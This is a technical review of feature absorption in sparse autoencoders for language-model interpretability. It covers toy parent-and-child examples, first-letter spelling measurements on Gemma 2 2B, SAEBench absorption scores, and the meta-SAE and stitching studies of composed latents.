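For a parent and child on their own, no dictionary with unit-length columns can reconstruct the inputs with a smaller sum of activations than full absorption. The activations that reconstruct x must add up to at least the length of x, because a path made of several steps can't be shorter than the straight line. That length is 1 for f and 1.41 for f + g, and full absorption uses exactly these amounts. This result covers only the toy case, since a real dictionary has to fit thousands of other features with the same latents. Research on the best solutions for whole dictionaries followed in 2025 and 2026.

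Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, generalised the result in another way. He assumed an L1 penalty, unit-length columns and an ideal encoder, but nothing about how the data arose. He found that if one latent fires only when another does, the dictionary can't even be a local optimum unless both latents write the same direction.

A small step along Chanin and colleagues' path shows why. Whenever the child's latent fires, the step reduces the parent's latent by a small fraction ε of the child's activation. It also adds ε times the parent's direction to the child's column, so the reconstruction stays the same. For each unit of the child's activation, the parent's activation falls by ε. Rescaling the child's column to length one raises the child's activation by about ε times the cosine similarity of the two directions. This increase is less than ε unless the directions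 coincide, so total activation falls. The step is always possible because the parent's latent is active whenever the child's is.

Dorrell checked his condition on an autoencoder for GPT-2 small. He found no pair among 3,700 latents that violated it on the kind of text used in training. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and they tended to be parent and child pairs. For example, a latent for French loan words fired widely on French text, including every time a latent for "as" or "like" fired. We would expect this pattern if training removes such pairs on the kind of text it uses. But the check doesn't measure how often training does so by creating exceptions in a latent for a concept that the network itself represents.

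Absorption may also be hard to undo through training once it has occurred. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that absorption patterns can be partial minima, where changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone does not lower the loss. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives a threshold for the L0 penalty above which "absorption" is the better strategy, but it uses the word for child features that collapse into one shared parent direction. Its theorem also compares only two fixed strategies.

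### The absorbing latent as a composed latent

The absorbed dictionary contains the directions f and f + g. The absorbing latent, f + g, is a composed latent of the sort that Till and Anders had worried about. A latent that seems to mean "short" represents "short" and "starts with S" together.

Fusing a parent and child feature requires no extra latents. The child never occurs without the parent, so there are only two combinations to represent, the parent alone and both together. Giving each its own latent takes two latents, the same number the features would need separately. By contrast, two unrelated features can occur in three combinations (either one alone, or both), so a dictionary needs three latents to give each combination its own. The coloured shapes needed nine latents instead of six, and Till's autoencoder had to drop a rare feature to free a latent for the combination.

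The same count holds for a parent with several children, if the children are mutually exclusive. "Animal", "dog" and "cat" give three combinations and three latents. As a dictionary gains latents for more animals, the "animal" latent can end up covering only the animals without a latent of their own. Dorrell describes absorption as feature splitting in which one of the specific categories is "none of the others".

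An autoencoder with more latents than features can fuse features even when there is no hierarchy between them. *Broken Latents*, a follow-up to the forum post, describes an autoencoder with eight latents and four independent features, each present in 20% of samples. It learned a latent for each feature, plus one for features 0 and 1 together. Of the remaining three latents, two died and one duplicated another. When features 0 and 1 were both present, which happens by chance in 4% of samples, only the combined latent fired. *Broken Latents* calls this very similar to absorption. As in absorption, one latent fires instead of two, but here that takes an extra latent.

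### Varying strengths and imperfect hierarchies

As with the coloured shapes, a single latent can't reconstruct both features exactly if their relative strength varies. The researchers let the parent's strength vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and kept the child's at 1. (The paper calls the same figure a variance.) The parent's latent then no longer fell completely silent:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
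|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. If the columns have length one, the child's latent adds about 0.78 of the parent's direction every time. The parent's latent adds the rest, which is 0.22 when the parent's strength is 1 and 0.12 when it is 0.90. When the strength is 0.75, the parent's latent adds nothing and the reconstruction slightly overshoots.

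When both strengths are 1, partial absorption lowers the sample's L1 penalty from 2 to 1.49 but leaves L0 at 2. With an L0 penalty, full absorption can still give a lower loss, even though it introduces some error. If one latent writes equal amounts of both features, the average squared error is 0.005 in these data, so full absorption gives the lower loss once each active latent adds more than that to the loss. Partial absorption is easy to miss, because a check of only whether the parent's latent fired would find nothing wrong in two of the three cases with both features.

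Absorption can also occur when the hierarchy is imperfect. In another test, the child occurred with the parent 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time. The parent's latent fired at 1.00 when the parent was alone but at 0.67 when the child was present. The child's latent fired at 0.95 when the child was alone and, by the same calculation, added about 0.3 of the absent parent feature to the reconstruction. This error persists because absorption reduces the L1 penalty in the other 95% of the child's cases. For small amounts of absorption, this reduction grows in proportion to the amount, while the squared error grows with its square. Some absorption therefore lowers the total loss, and a higher L1 penalty makes larger amounts beneficial.

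The forum post tested the effect of the penalty directly. When the researchers raised the L1 weight from 0.005 to 0.02, the parent's latent stopped firing on samples with both features. The child's latent fired at 1.40 on those samples and at 0.70 on samples with the child alone. Its encoder also contained some of the parent's direction, which the researchers could not explain. A likely reason is that a decoder column that combines both features fits the child alone best at half strength, where the squared error is 0.5, compared with 1 at full strength. To fire at half strength on the child alone and at full strength when both features are present, the latent needs an encoder that detects the parent.

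The experiments support a narrower claim than the post's conclusion that absorption will happen "any time features co-occur". Independent features also occur together by chance, and the same autoencoder recovered them perfectly when it had one latent for each. Absorption appeared with a strict hierarchy and with a hierarchy that had few exceptions, but the post reports no results for correlations between these cases and independence. Strict hierarchies are still common enough to worry about, since every dog is an animal and every 3 is a number.

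### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Absorption depends on a mismatch between encoder and decoder, so the researchers also tried tied autoencoders, which rule out that mismatch. On the toy data, tying the weights eliminated absorption, and the autoencoder recovered all four features.

A tied latent that writes f must also read along f, so it fires whenever the parent is present. If the dictionary also contained the fused direction f + g, the reconstruction of a sample with both features would include the parent twice. More generally, *Broken Latents* points out that tied latents interfere with one another unless they are at right angles, which f and f + g are not.

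Tying the encoder and decoder weights also prevented absorption when features were in superposition. The researchers placed ten features in nine dimensions, with pairwise cosine similarities of about 0.1 in magnitude, and again made one feature the child of another. The untied autoencoder absorbed the parent, while the tied one recovered every direction. However, the tied autoencoder no longer reconstructed the data perfectly, because its encoder can't use different directions from its decoder to reduce interference from other features.

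These data were favourable to tied weights, because the child was present in only a fifth of the parent's cases. A tied dictionary could instead use the two diagonal directions f + g and f − g, scaled to length one, which are also at right angles and reconstruct every sample perfectly. Their total activation is 1.41 whether or not the child is present. When the latents match the true features, the total is 1 for the parent alone and 2 for both. The diagonals therefore have the lower average L1 penalty once the child is present in more than about 41% of the parent's cases. A single word such as "short" makes up far less than 41% of the words that start with S, but some child features are more common.

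Readers of the forum post pointed out that early sparse autoencoders had tied weights. Bricken and colleagues untied them after finding that the encoder and decoder learned different directions, which seemed to help separate similar features. One of the post's authors replied that absorption would produce the same difference. So the difference alone can't show that untied weights find better latents. Another reader called untied weights "a weird hack" but warned that, on real problems, giving them up greatly reduces sparsity. The reply was that this reduction might not be a problem if the extra sparsity came from absorption, since some of a model's real features, such as "noun" or "verb", are probably active much of the time.

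A third reader suggested keeping untied weights and comparing the passages that best match a latent's encoder direction with those that best match its decoder direction. A discrepancy would suggest absorption.

*Broken Latents* found a more serious limit to tied weights. Its tied autoencoders recovered a parent and two children when there were more latents than features, but not when there were fewer. In one test, 20 features at right angles to one another shared five latents. When the features were independent, the autoencoder learned only the five that contributed most to the error. When two of those five were made children of a feature too weak to get its own latent, each child's latent took on part of the parent's direction and a negative part of the other child's. The negative parts probably correct for samples with both children, where the two latents would otherwise add too much of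 the parent's direction.

This case is closer to hedging than to absorption because the parent has no latent. It matters for language models anyway, because they almost certainly have more features than any dictionary trained on them has latents. When the researchers trained tied autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, they still found latents that seemed to have absorbed other features.

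## Late 2024 to 2026: measuring absorption in language models

To measure how often absorption happens in language models, Chanin and colleagues needed a parent concept with reliable labels. They chose the first letter of a word because the labels are easy to produce and each letter is the parent of every token that starts with it. A language model receives tokens, not letters, so it can name a word's first letter only if it has learned how the word's tokens are spelled.

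They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and with Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders for its layers. Their prompts gave a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then a new word whose first letter the model had to give. They recorded the model's activation at the new word and trained a probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens, keeping the rest for testing.

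### A latent for "starts with S" that misses "short"

One autoencoder for layer 3 has about 16,000 latents, and about 59 are active on a typical token. Its latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires instead, as it does on other forms of the word, such as "SHORT".

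The decoder column of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth that of latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the probe's direction.

This overlap doesn't show that the model uses latent 1085 for spelling. The researchers tested that by ablation, which means setting a latent's activation to zero and measuring how the model's output changes. They added the autoencoder's reconstruction error back in so that inserting the autoencoder didn't itself change the output. They measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5.

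So the answer depends on something in latent 1085's output. That could still be the identity of the word, from which later layers might derive the spelling. To test this, the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent's output and repeated the ablation. Ablating the remainder had no significant effect, so the answer depended on the "starts with S" component.

Absorption also matters for controlling a model through its latents. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on one for another letter. In layers 7 to 9, the best autoencoders allowed substantial changes on average, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would explain some of these failures, because switching off the "S" latent has no effect on a word where it was already inactive.

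### Counting cases by ablation

To measure absorption across many autoencoders, Chanin and colleagues turned the case study into a procedure for each letter:

1. Find the main latents. Train a classifier for the letter on the single most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on (k-sparse probing). Add a latent to the main set only if it raises F1 by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the tokens on which every main latent is silent but the probe is right. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
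3. Estimate the effect of ablating each latent on these tokens.
4. Count a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.
5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

The first step prevents harmless splitting, such as separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L, from counting as absorption. Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and judged that any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would also work. The cosine threshold is weak by itself, because about one in nine random directions would pass it in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2 2B's activations. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the ablation.

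"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. It varied greatly between letters in the first-letter spelling task but had no obvious pattern across layers. Absorption also appeared in autoencoders trained for the paper, using an L1 penalty on Qwen2 0.5B and either L1 or TopK on Llama 3.2 1B.

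As the number of active latents increased, the latent for a letter tended to shift from high precision and low recall to low precision and high recall. F1 was best at about 25 to 50 active latents in layers 0 to 12 and about 50 to 100 in later layers. Even at those settings, no autoencoder had latents that matched the probes.

The procedure works only in layers 0 to 17 of the model's 26 layers. Around layer 18, the model copies the first letter from the word's position to the position where it answers. After that, ablating a latent at the word's position has almost no effect, whether or not the latent has absorbed the letter.

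The procedure also undercounts absorption in the layers where it works. It misses cases where two latents share the parent's direction equally, because neither has a clear lead, and it misses partial absorption, because the main latent still fires. Chanin and colleagues accepted the undercount because they wanted to establish beyond doubt that absorption occurs.

### Replacing ablation with projections

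*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) included a broader measure of absorption among its eight tests for autoencoders and reported results for more than 200 of them. Chanin implemented the absorption test with Till, whose forum post had warned about fused features a year earlier. They replaced ablation with a calculation of how much of the probe's direction each latent adds to the reconstruction. For a latent with activation z and decoder column d, this contribution is z(d · p), where p is the unit vector in the probe's direction.

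Let M be the total from the main latents and A the total from the other latents that count as absorbing. An input gets a score only if the probe classifies it correctly and M is smaller than the amount of p in the original activation. The score is then

absorption = A / (A + M)

All other inputs that the probe gets right score zero, and the autoencoder's score is the average. A score of 0.3 for a word would mean that other latents supply 30% of the autoencoder's representation of the word's first letter.

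The ten words in the table show how the two measures differ. The words come from an illustration in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026), but the amounts are invented. Suppose the probe classifies all ten correctly, each activation contains 10 units of the probe's direction, and each unit a latent writes adds 1 to the model's spelling score.

| Word | Units from the main latent | Units from other latents | Absorbed by the ablation measure? | SAEBench score |
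|---|---|---|---|---|
| sand, sun, sea, soap, star, sharp | 10 each | 0 | No | 0 each |
| slow | 6 | 3 | No | 0.33 |
| short | 0 | 9, from one latent | Yes | 1 |
| small | 0 | 8, from two latents equally | No | 1 |
| sound | 0 | 0.5, spread over several latents | No | 1 |

The ablation measure gives a rate of 10%, and the SAEBench score is 33%. Most of the difference comes from "slow" and "small", where the absorption is partial or shared. Karvonen and colleagues found that such cases made up most of the absorption in some autoencoders. The SAEBench measure also works at every layer. After about half an hour of setup, it takes about 26 minutes per autoencoder on a single graphics card.

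The score counts "sound" as absorption, but the other latents supply only a twentieth of the missing direction, so it is better described as an ordinary miss. The definition allows for a minimum share from the other latents, a minimum cosine similarity with the probe and a maximum number of absorbing latents, but the published settings make all three ineffective. Any latent that adds a positive amount of the probe's direction therefore counts, and when the main latents are inactive, the score is 1 however little the others add. With dozens of latents active on a token, some will probably point slightly towards the probe by chance. Requiring the others to supply at least a tenth of the direction would exclude "sound" and lower the average to 23%.

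Using projections instead of ablations also loses the causal evidence, because a latent can write some of the probe's direction without the model using it. The ablations ruled this out for "short", but the SAEBench score can't rule it out for any word.

### What the scores show across designs and models

Karvonen and colleagues compared seven sparse autoencoder designs trained on the same data, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, of which 20 to 1,000 were active at a time. On Gemma 2 2B, the basic ReLU design with an L1 penalty had the worst absorption scores, possibly because L1, unlike L0, rewards even partial absorption.

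Autoencoders with better reconstruction did not reliably have less absorption. For example, gated autoencoders, which compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires, recovered more of the model's performance at a given sparsity than autoencoders trained with p-annealing, which gradually moves the sparsity penalty from L1 towards L0. But the p-annealing autoencoders consistently had less absorption.

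The trends with width and sparsity matched those from the ablation measure. Absorption fell as the number of active latents rose, and it increased with width in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka autoencoders. It also increased with width in the Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which had from 16,000 to a million latents.

Two later papers give absorption figures for particular models. Gupte and colleagues studied how pruning (deleting some of a model's weights) affects existing autoencoders, and measured absorption in the unpruned models for comparison. *AbsTopK* (2025) compares TopK and JumpReLU with a variant of TopK that lets latents take negative values.

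| Model and layers | Autoencoders | Average absorption | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layers 0–8 | Gemma Scope | 6.7% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layers 9–17 | Gemma Scope | 6.7% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layers 18–25 | Gemma Scope | 12.1% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, average over layers | Gemma Scope | 10.0% | 6.5% |
| Mistral 7B, average over three layers | Public autoencoders | 42.9% | 41.5% |
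| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | TopK / JumpReLU / AbsTopK | 24% / 25% / 27% | – |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 14 | TopK / JumpReLU / AbsTopK | 32% / 31% / 30% | – |
| Qwen3 4B, layers 18 and 20 | AbsTopK | 21% and 20% | – |

The last column is a second SAEBench result. *AdaptiveK* (2025), which proposes another autoencoder design, describes it as the share of a letter's cases that meet the conditions for full absorption. These conditions must differ from those used for the average score. If every fully absorbed case scored 1, the average would be at least as high as the share of such cases, but in the late layers of Gemma 2 2B the average is lower than that share.

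The table suggests that absorption is common after layer 17, where the ablation measure couldn't be used. It doesn't establish a typical rate for language models, or even for one model. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, the average is about 7% with one set of autoencoders and 24 to 32% with another. Differences in width, sparsity and training could all contribute. Mistral's much higher figure is hard to interpret for the same reason, and Gupte and colleagues caution against comparing its size with the others because it covers only three layers.

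Small differences between designs are even less informative. TopK has the least absorption of the three designs at layer 12 and the most at layer 14, and the gaps are no more than three percentage points. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit, compared four similar Matryoshka variants, each trained from three random starts, and found that only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished them. It excluded absorption because that measure tests for one specific failure, so the audit doesn't estimate how much the absorption score varies by chance.

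Scores for very small models may not measure absorption. The test needs a model that represents first letters well, and according to SAEBench, the results are reliable only for models with at least about two billion parameters. Gupte and colleagues therefore excluded Pythia 70M, for which *AbsTopK* lists absorption of 46 to 53%. Karvonen and colleagues found substantially different patterns in Pythia 160M than in Gemma 2 2B, and suspected that the smaller model represents such concepts only weakly.

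A poor autoencoder can also have a good absorption score. When Gupte and colleagues deleted the half of Gemma 2 2B's weights with the smallest values, the autoencoders explained 79% of the variance instead of 88%, and their score on a test of removing unwanted correlations fell from 0.28 to 0.18. But average absorption fell slightly too, from 8.4% to 8.0%. *AdaptiveK* reports less absorption in its autoencoders than in SAEBench's, but its autoencoders were trained on only 250,000 tokens, compared with 500 million for SAEBench's. Its design may be better, but its autoencoders might also not have trained long enough to form the specific latents that absorb.

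### Whether first letters are a special case

Nearly all these measurements concern spelling, which is an unusual thing for a model to represent. Every word has a first letter, but it seldom matters much for predicting the next word. Many words also have their own latent, and a token can't be two words at once, so absorption needs no extra latents. Because these conditions favour absorption, the rates for letters may overstate how often it affects other concepts. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that tests with labels cover only a small part of what a model represents.

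A more basic objection is that "starts with S" might be our concept rather than the model's. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as the set of inputs it applies to. By that definition, "starts with S, except for 'short'" is also a concept, even though it has no name. The ablations are fairly good evidence against this objection in the case of "short", because they showed that the model used the same direction for it as for other words that start with S, so the exception came from the autoencoder.

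First letters are also simple enough for a single latent to detect. Zhang and colleagues prove that a ReLU latent can match a concept exactly if and only if one flat boundary can separate all its examples from everything else. A linear probe uses such a boundary, so where the probe succeeds, an encoder row with the right offset could too. The misses therefore come from the training objective and how well training optimizes it, not from a limit of the encoder.

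Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) ran the broadest test on other concepts in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained TopK autoencoders with widths from 512 to 131,072 on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They looked for latents that matched parents and children in three hierarchies: word prefixes (such as "a" and "ab"), geography and biological species. For each concept, they chose the latent and firing threshold with the best F1 on one set of examples and measured F1 on another.

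Average F1 was highest at one of the two largest widths at every level of all three hierarchies, whereas the parents should have become harder to find if wider dictionaries always absorbed more. For the prefix "a", F1 first fell as the dictionary grew, then rose again. But the number of active latents also rose with width, from 32 to 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest ones, the dip disappeared. They concluded that too tight a limit on active latents may be the main cause of splitting.

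This is consistent with the toy BatchTopK autoencoder, which allowed slightly too few active latents for its features. It also fits the SAEBench finding that absorption falls as more latents are active. The results on width are harder to reconcile, since Gemma Scope dictionaries got worse as width increased up to a million latents. The two studies used different kinds of models and measured different things. F1 shows whether some latent fires on the right inputs, but not whether a child's latent also writes part of the parent's direction. A partly absorbed parent that still fires weakly could therefore have a high F1.

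Peng and colleagues also searched their widest Gemini dictionary for latents that fire together as parent and child. They found 114,762 pairs. In one, a food latent was the parent of a potato latent, which was itself the parent of a hash brown latent. Full absorption would have prevented such pairs. The way sparsity is enforced may explain part of the contrast with Dorrell, who had found no such pairs for GPT-2 small on the kind of text used in training. His result assumes an L1 penalty, which discourages keeping both latents active, while a TopK autoencoder does not penalize a second latent as long as the total number active stays within its limit.

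## Late 2024 to 2025: taking learned latents apart

Unlike the first-letter tests, an approach that began in 2024 needs no labels. It compares dictionaries with one another or breaks a dictionary's decoder columns into parts. Leask and colleagues used it to ask whether sparse autoencoders find canonical units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic (indivisible). Bricken and colleagues' conjecture about "true features" implied that a wide enough dictionary would contain such a set.

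### Stitching a wide dictionary into a narrow one

A wider dictionary might use its extra latents to add information that a narrower one lacks, or to describe the same information with fewer active latents. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask tested this by training eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 small using an L1 penalty. They added the output of each latent in the 1,536-latent dictionary separately to the 768-latent dictionary's reconstruction and measured the change in squared error. The error falls if the latent supplies something missing, but rises if the narrower dictionary already includes that direction, because the reconstruction then contains it twice.

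The result depended strongly on the cosine similarity between the added latent's decoder column and the closest column in the narrower dictionary. Bussmann and Leask called latents with a similarity of 0.7 or less novel latents, and those above 0.7 reconstruction latents.

| Highest cosine similarity | Number of latents | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less (novel) | 657 | 628 | 29 |
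| Above 0.7 (reconstruction) | 879 | 281 | 598 |

One novel latent fires on "make sure". The closest latent in the narrower dictionary fires on words such as "suggest" and "note", and the two latents have a cosine similarity of only 0.35. Adding all 657 novel latents lowered the error by almost 10%.

The threshold classified 43% of the latents in this pair as novel, though the post's summary gives about 35% as a general figure. When judged by reconstruction error instead, 59% improved the reconstruction. The difference comes mainly from the 281 latents that resemble an existing one but still reduce the error.

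Bussmann and Leask called their threshold somewhat arbitrary, but a simple case gives nearly the same number. Suppose an activation is the sum of two perpendicular parts, f and g. The narrow dictionary already reconstructs f, and the added latent reconstructs both f and g. Before stitching, g is missing, so the error is the squared size of g. After stitching, g is correct but f is counted twice, so the error is the squared size of f. Stitching therefore lowers the error only if g is larger than f, which means the added latent's cosine similarity with f is below 0.71.

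A reconstruction latent can still contain a new feature, because at a cosine similarity of 0.8, 36% of its squared length lies in a new direction. An absorbing latent has this form. The threshold also doesn't carry over between models. For two Gemma Scope dictionaries, Leask and colleagues had to lower it to 0.4, perhaps because several latents in the narrower dictionary together already covered much of what each latent in the wider one wrote.

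Adding a reconstruction latent usually does harm, so Bussmann and Leask swapped such latents instead. They linked latents across the two dictionaries whose similarity exceeded 0.7, then swapped each linked group as a whole. Most swaps raised the error slightly, but almost all lowered the number of active latents. This is fairly direct evidence that a wider dictionary uses part of its width to increase sparsity.

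They also built dictionaries without these latents by collecting only the novel ones from dictionaries of successive widths and retraining the decoder. One with about 40,000 latents reconstructed activations better than the ordinary dictionary with 98,304. But the collected dictionaries were much less sparse. One with 10,485 latents had about 110 active at a time, compared with 44 for an ordinary dictionary of 12,288. Bussmann and Leask weren't sure whether this was a drawback, since low L0 may matter only as a proxy for interpretability.

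Differences between training runs explain little of the novelty of these latents. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of equal width, 94% of latents had a counterpart with similarity above 0.7. But two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B from different random starts shared only about 30% of their latents. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes cases with limited training where reconstruction appeared to have converged, but the similarity between runs was within 1.5% of the level for random dictionaries. These results cast doubt on whether autoencoders learn a unique set of latents, even at a fixed width.

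### An autoencoder trained on decoder columns

Some reconstruction latents were close to several narrower latents at once, as a "blue square" latent would be close to both "blue" and "square". This suggested that wide dictionaries contain composed latents, and Leask and colleagues looked for their parts with a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder of another one. They proceeded as follows:

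1. Take the decoder of a trained autoencoder, in this case the GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. Each column is a list of 768 numbers.
2. Treat every column as one training example. This gives only 49,152 examples, so training passes over them 2,000 times.
3. Train a much narrower autoencoder, with 2,304 meta-latents, to reconstruct the columns. Use BatchTopK to allow four active meta-latents per column on average, so that some columns can have more parts than others.
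4. Read the meta-latents active on a column as the parts of that latent.

Without the limit of about four directions per column, the meta-SAE's 2,304 directions could reconstruct every column perfectly, because the space has only 768 dimensions. With the limit, the meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5% of a random column. Training the directions would raise that figure, though probably nowhere near 55%. Real columns are easier to compress than random ones because they concentrate in the directions where activations vary most, so a fairer baseline would use random columns with the same spread as the real ones.

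The latent for Albert Einstein had six parts: science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The parts of the rugby latent included sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. The latent for the Android operating system had parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

The strengths of the Einstein latent's parts ranged from 0.31 for science to 0.19 for the capital E. The squares of these strengths add up to 0.37, so the parts account for a little over a third of the column's squared length if they are at right angles. The rest may be specific to Einstein, or it may divide further.

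Leask and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether such parts were meaningful. The model first described each latent from passages on which the latent fired, then described each meta-latent by what the latents containing it had in common. Finally, it was given the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and had to pick that latent from five candidates. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

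The test was fairly easy because the four wrong answers were random latents. Someone given "science", "famous people" and "Germany" could pick Einstein over rugby even if those parts were inaccurate. A latent for Edison would have been harder to rule out. The descriptions of the parts were also based partly on the latent to be identified, but this probably helped little, since a meta-latent is active on about 85 latents on average. Readable labels are weak evidence in any case. Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders with some weights frozen at random scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

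The parts resemble what a narrow dictionary learns directly from activations, which is a better reason to take them seriously. Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from an ordinary dictionary of similar width and retrained the encoder. This made the reconstruction of the columns only slightly worse.

### Three ways for a column to be a sum

Leask and colleagues concluded that wide dictionaries contain composed latents because of the sparsity penalty, as the arithmetic for coloured shapes would suggest. But a decoder column can also be a sum because the latent has absorbed its parents, or because the network itself places related concepts close together. These readings differ in what they predict:

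| Reading | What the network represents | Latents for the parts when the Einstein latent fires | If the dictionary may use more active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | "Scientist", "German" and so on, but no separate Einstein feature | Silent or missing | Latents for the parts replace the Einstein latent |
| Absorption | An Einstein feature as well as the general ones | Silent, although probes detect the parts | The general latents fire again, and the Einstein column loses their directions |
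| Geometric closeness | An Einstein direction that already lies near "scientist" | Active as usual | The column keeps its parts |

A meta-SAE alone can't determine whether a latent combines several features or represents a single one, because it trains only on decoder columns, which don't show when a latent fires. Suppose the column for an Einstein latent lies at 45 degrees to the "scientist" direction. The latent might combine "scientist" with a perpendicular Einstein feature, or the network might have a single Einstein direction at that angle. The column is the same in both cases, so the meta-SAE decomposes it the same way.

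Every occurrence of "Einstein" starts with a capital E, so the "starts with E" part of that latent could come from absorption, as with "short". Absorption is a poor explanation for the Californian cities in the Android latent, because most texts about Android don't mention a Californian city. Closeness seems more likely there, perhaps through the technology companies based in California. One column could easily contain parts of both kinds.

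If a child feature never occurs without its parent (a strict parent and child), even a complete record of the activations may not determine the child's direction. An activation f + g could contain a parent with direction f and a child with direction g, or a child whose own direction is f + g. Peng and colleagues point out that the step towards absorption also works in reverse, removing some of the parent's direction from the child's column without changing the reconstruction or which latents are active. The child's direction is then partly a matter of convention, and it is more useful to ask whether later layers use the f component as they do on other inputs. The ablations for "short" settled this for one spelling feature.

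The meta-SAE work also included a small causal test with cities. Replacing GPT-2's Tokyo latent with its Paris latent made the model place Tokyo in France and Europe, with French as its language and the euro as its currency. Removing three of Tokyo's parts and adding only Paris's part for words from Romance languages changed the language and currency but not the country or continent. So the parts can have separate effects on the model. But the researchers found the successful edits by trying every combination, and one edit that moved Tokyo to France used a part for words ending in "-us". Separate effects are also consistent with all three readings.

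Peng and colleagues come closer to separating the readings, because they looked at both what latents write and when they fire. They took the latents of their widest dictionary for the Gemini embedding model as reference directions and expressed narrower latents as mixtures of them. The table shows some of the latents for words starting with "a" and "ab", with their recall on three groups of words:

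| Width | What the latent writes | Recall on "ab" | Recall on "ap" | Recall on "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.91 "a", plus small amounts of two-letter prefixes | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 0.92 "a", 0.10 "ah" | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 2,048 | 0.85 "ab", 0.36 "a" | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 131,072 | "a" | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 131,072 | "ab" | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At width 2,048, the "a" latent missed about three-quarters of the "ab" words and the "ab" latent wrote some of the "a" direction, both as absorption predicts. In the widest dictionary, the "a" latent fired on nearly all the words again. The median cosine similarity among the columns of 22 latents for prefixes starting with "a" also fell, from 0.144 at width 32,768 to 0.008 at width 131,072. The columns should have stayed similar if the network had forced them to be.

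This is good evidence that closeness isn't the whole explanation, but it has limits. The example is again about spelling, and the number of active latents rose with width, so the comparison doesn't isolate width. The widest latents look pure in the table because they define the reference directions. A wide TopK dictionary could also make related columns nearly perpendicular even if the network's own directions were not, because a parent's direction can be moved between columns.

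### Whether to choose a width or change the training

Leask and colleagues took their results to mean that no single width gives a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features, because narrow dictionaries miss information and wide ones contain latents that can be decomposed further. They recommended trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task, while others look for another way to find canonical units. They were uncertain whether such units exist, and noted that they had studied only two models and no very large dictionaries.

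Their own tests on tasks modestly support this advice. They trained classifiers on single latents for eight data sets, such as product reviews labelled by sentiment, and found that the effect of width on accuracy varied between data sets. They also ablated the latents most relevant to one class and checked whether classifiers for other classes were unaffected. Scores on this test, Targeted Probe Perturbation, tended to fall with width. But *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* later found the test unreliable and advised against using it to evaluate autoencoders. The advice is also hard to follow in exploratory work, where researchers use a dictionary to find concepts they haven't labelled and so have no task score to compare.

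The stitching result is weaker evidence against canonical units than the meta-SAE result. A narrow dictionary could be incomplete and still contain only correct features, with wider ones adding rarer features to the same list. Peng and colleagues predict this pattern, and found that about 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in every wider dictionary up to 131,072. This is compatible with the stitching result, which concerns what the narrow dictionary lacks rather than whether its directions reappear in wider ones.

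But the 70% can include composed latents. Peng and colleagues also used a similarity threshold of 0.7, and a latent that is an equal mix of two perpendicular features has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. The mixed "ab" latent at width 2,048 would easily count as a match for the pure one. Persistence at this threshold shows that dictionaries share roughly the same directions, but their atoms may still differ.

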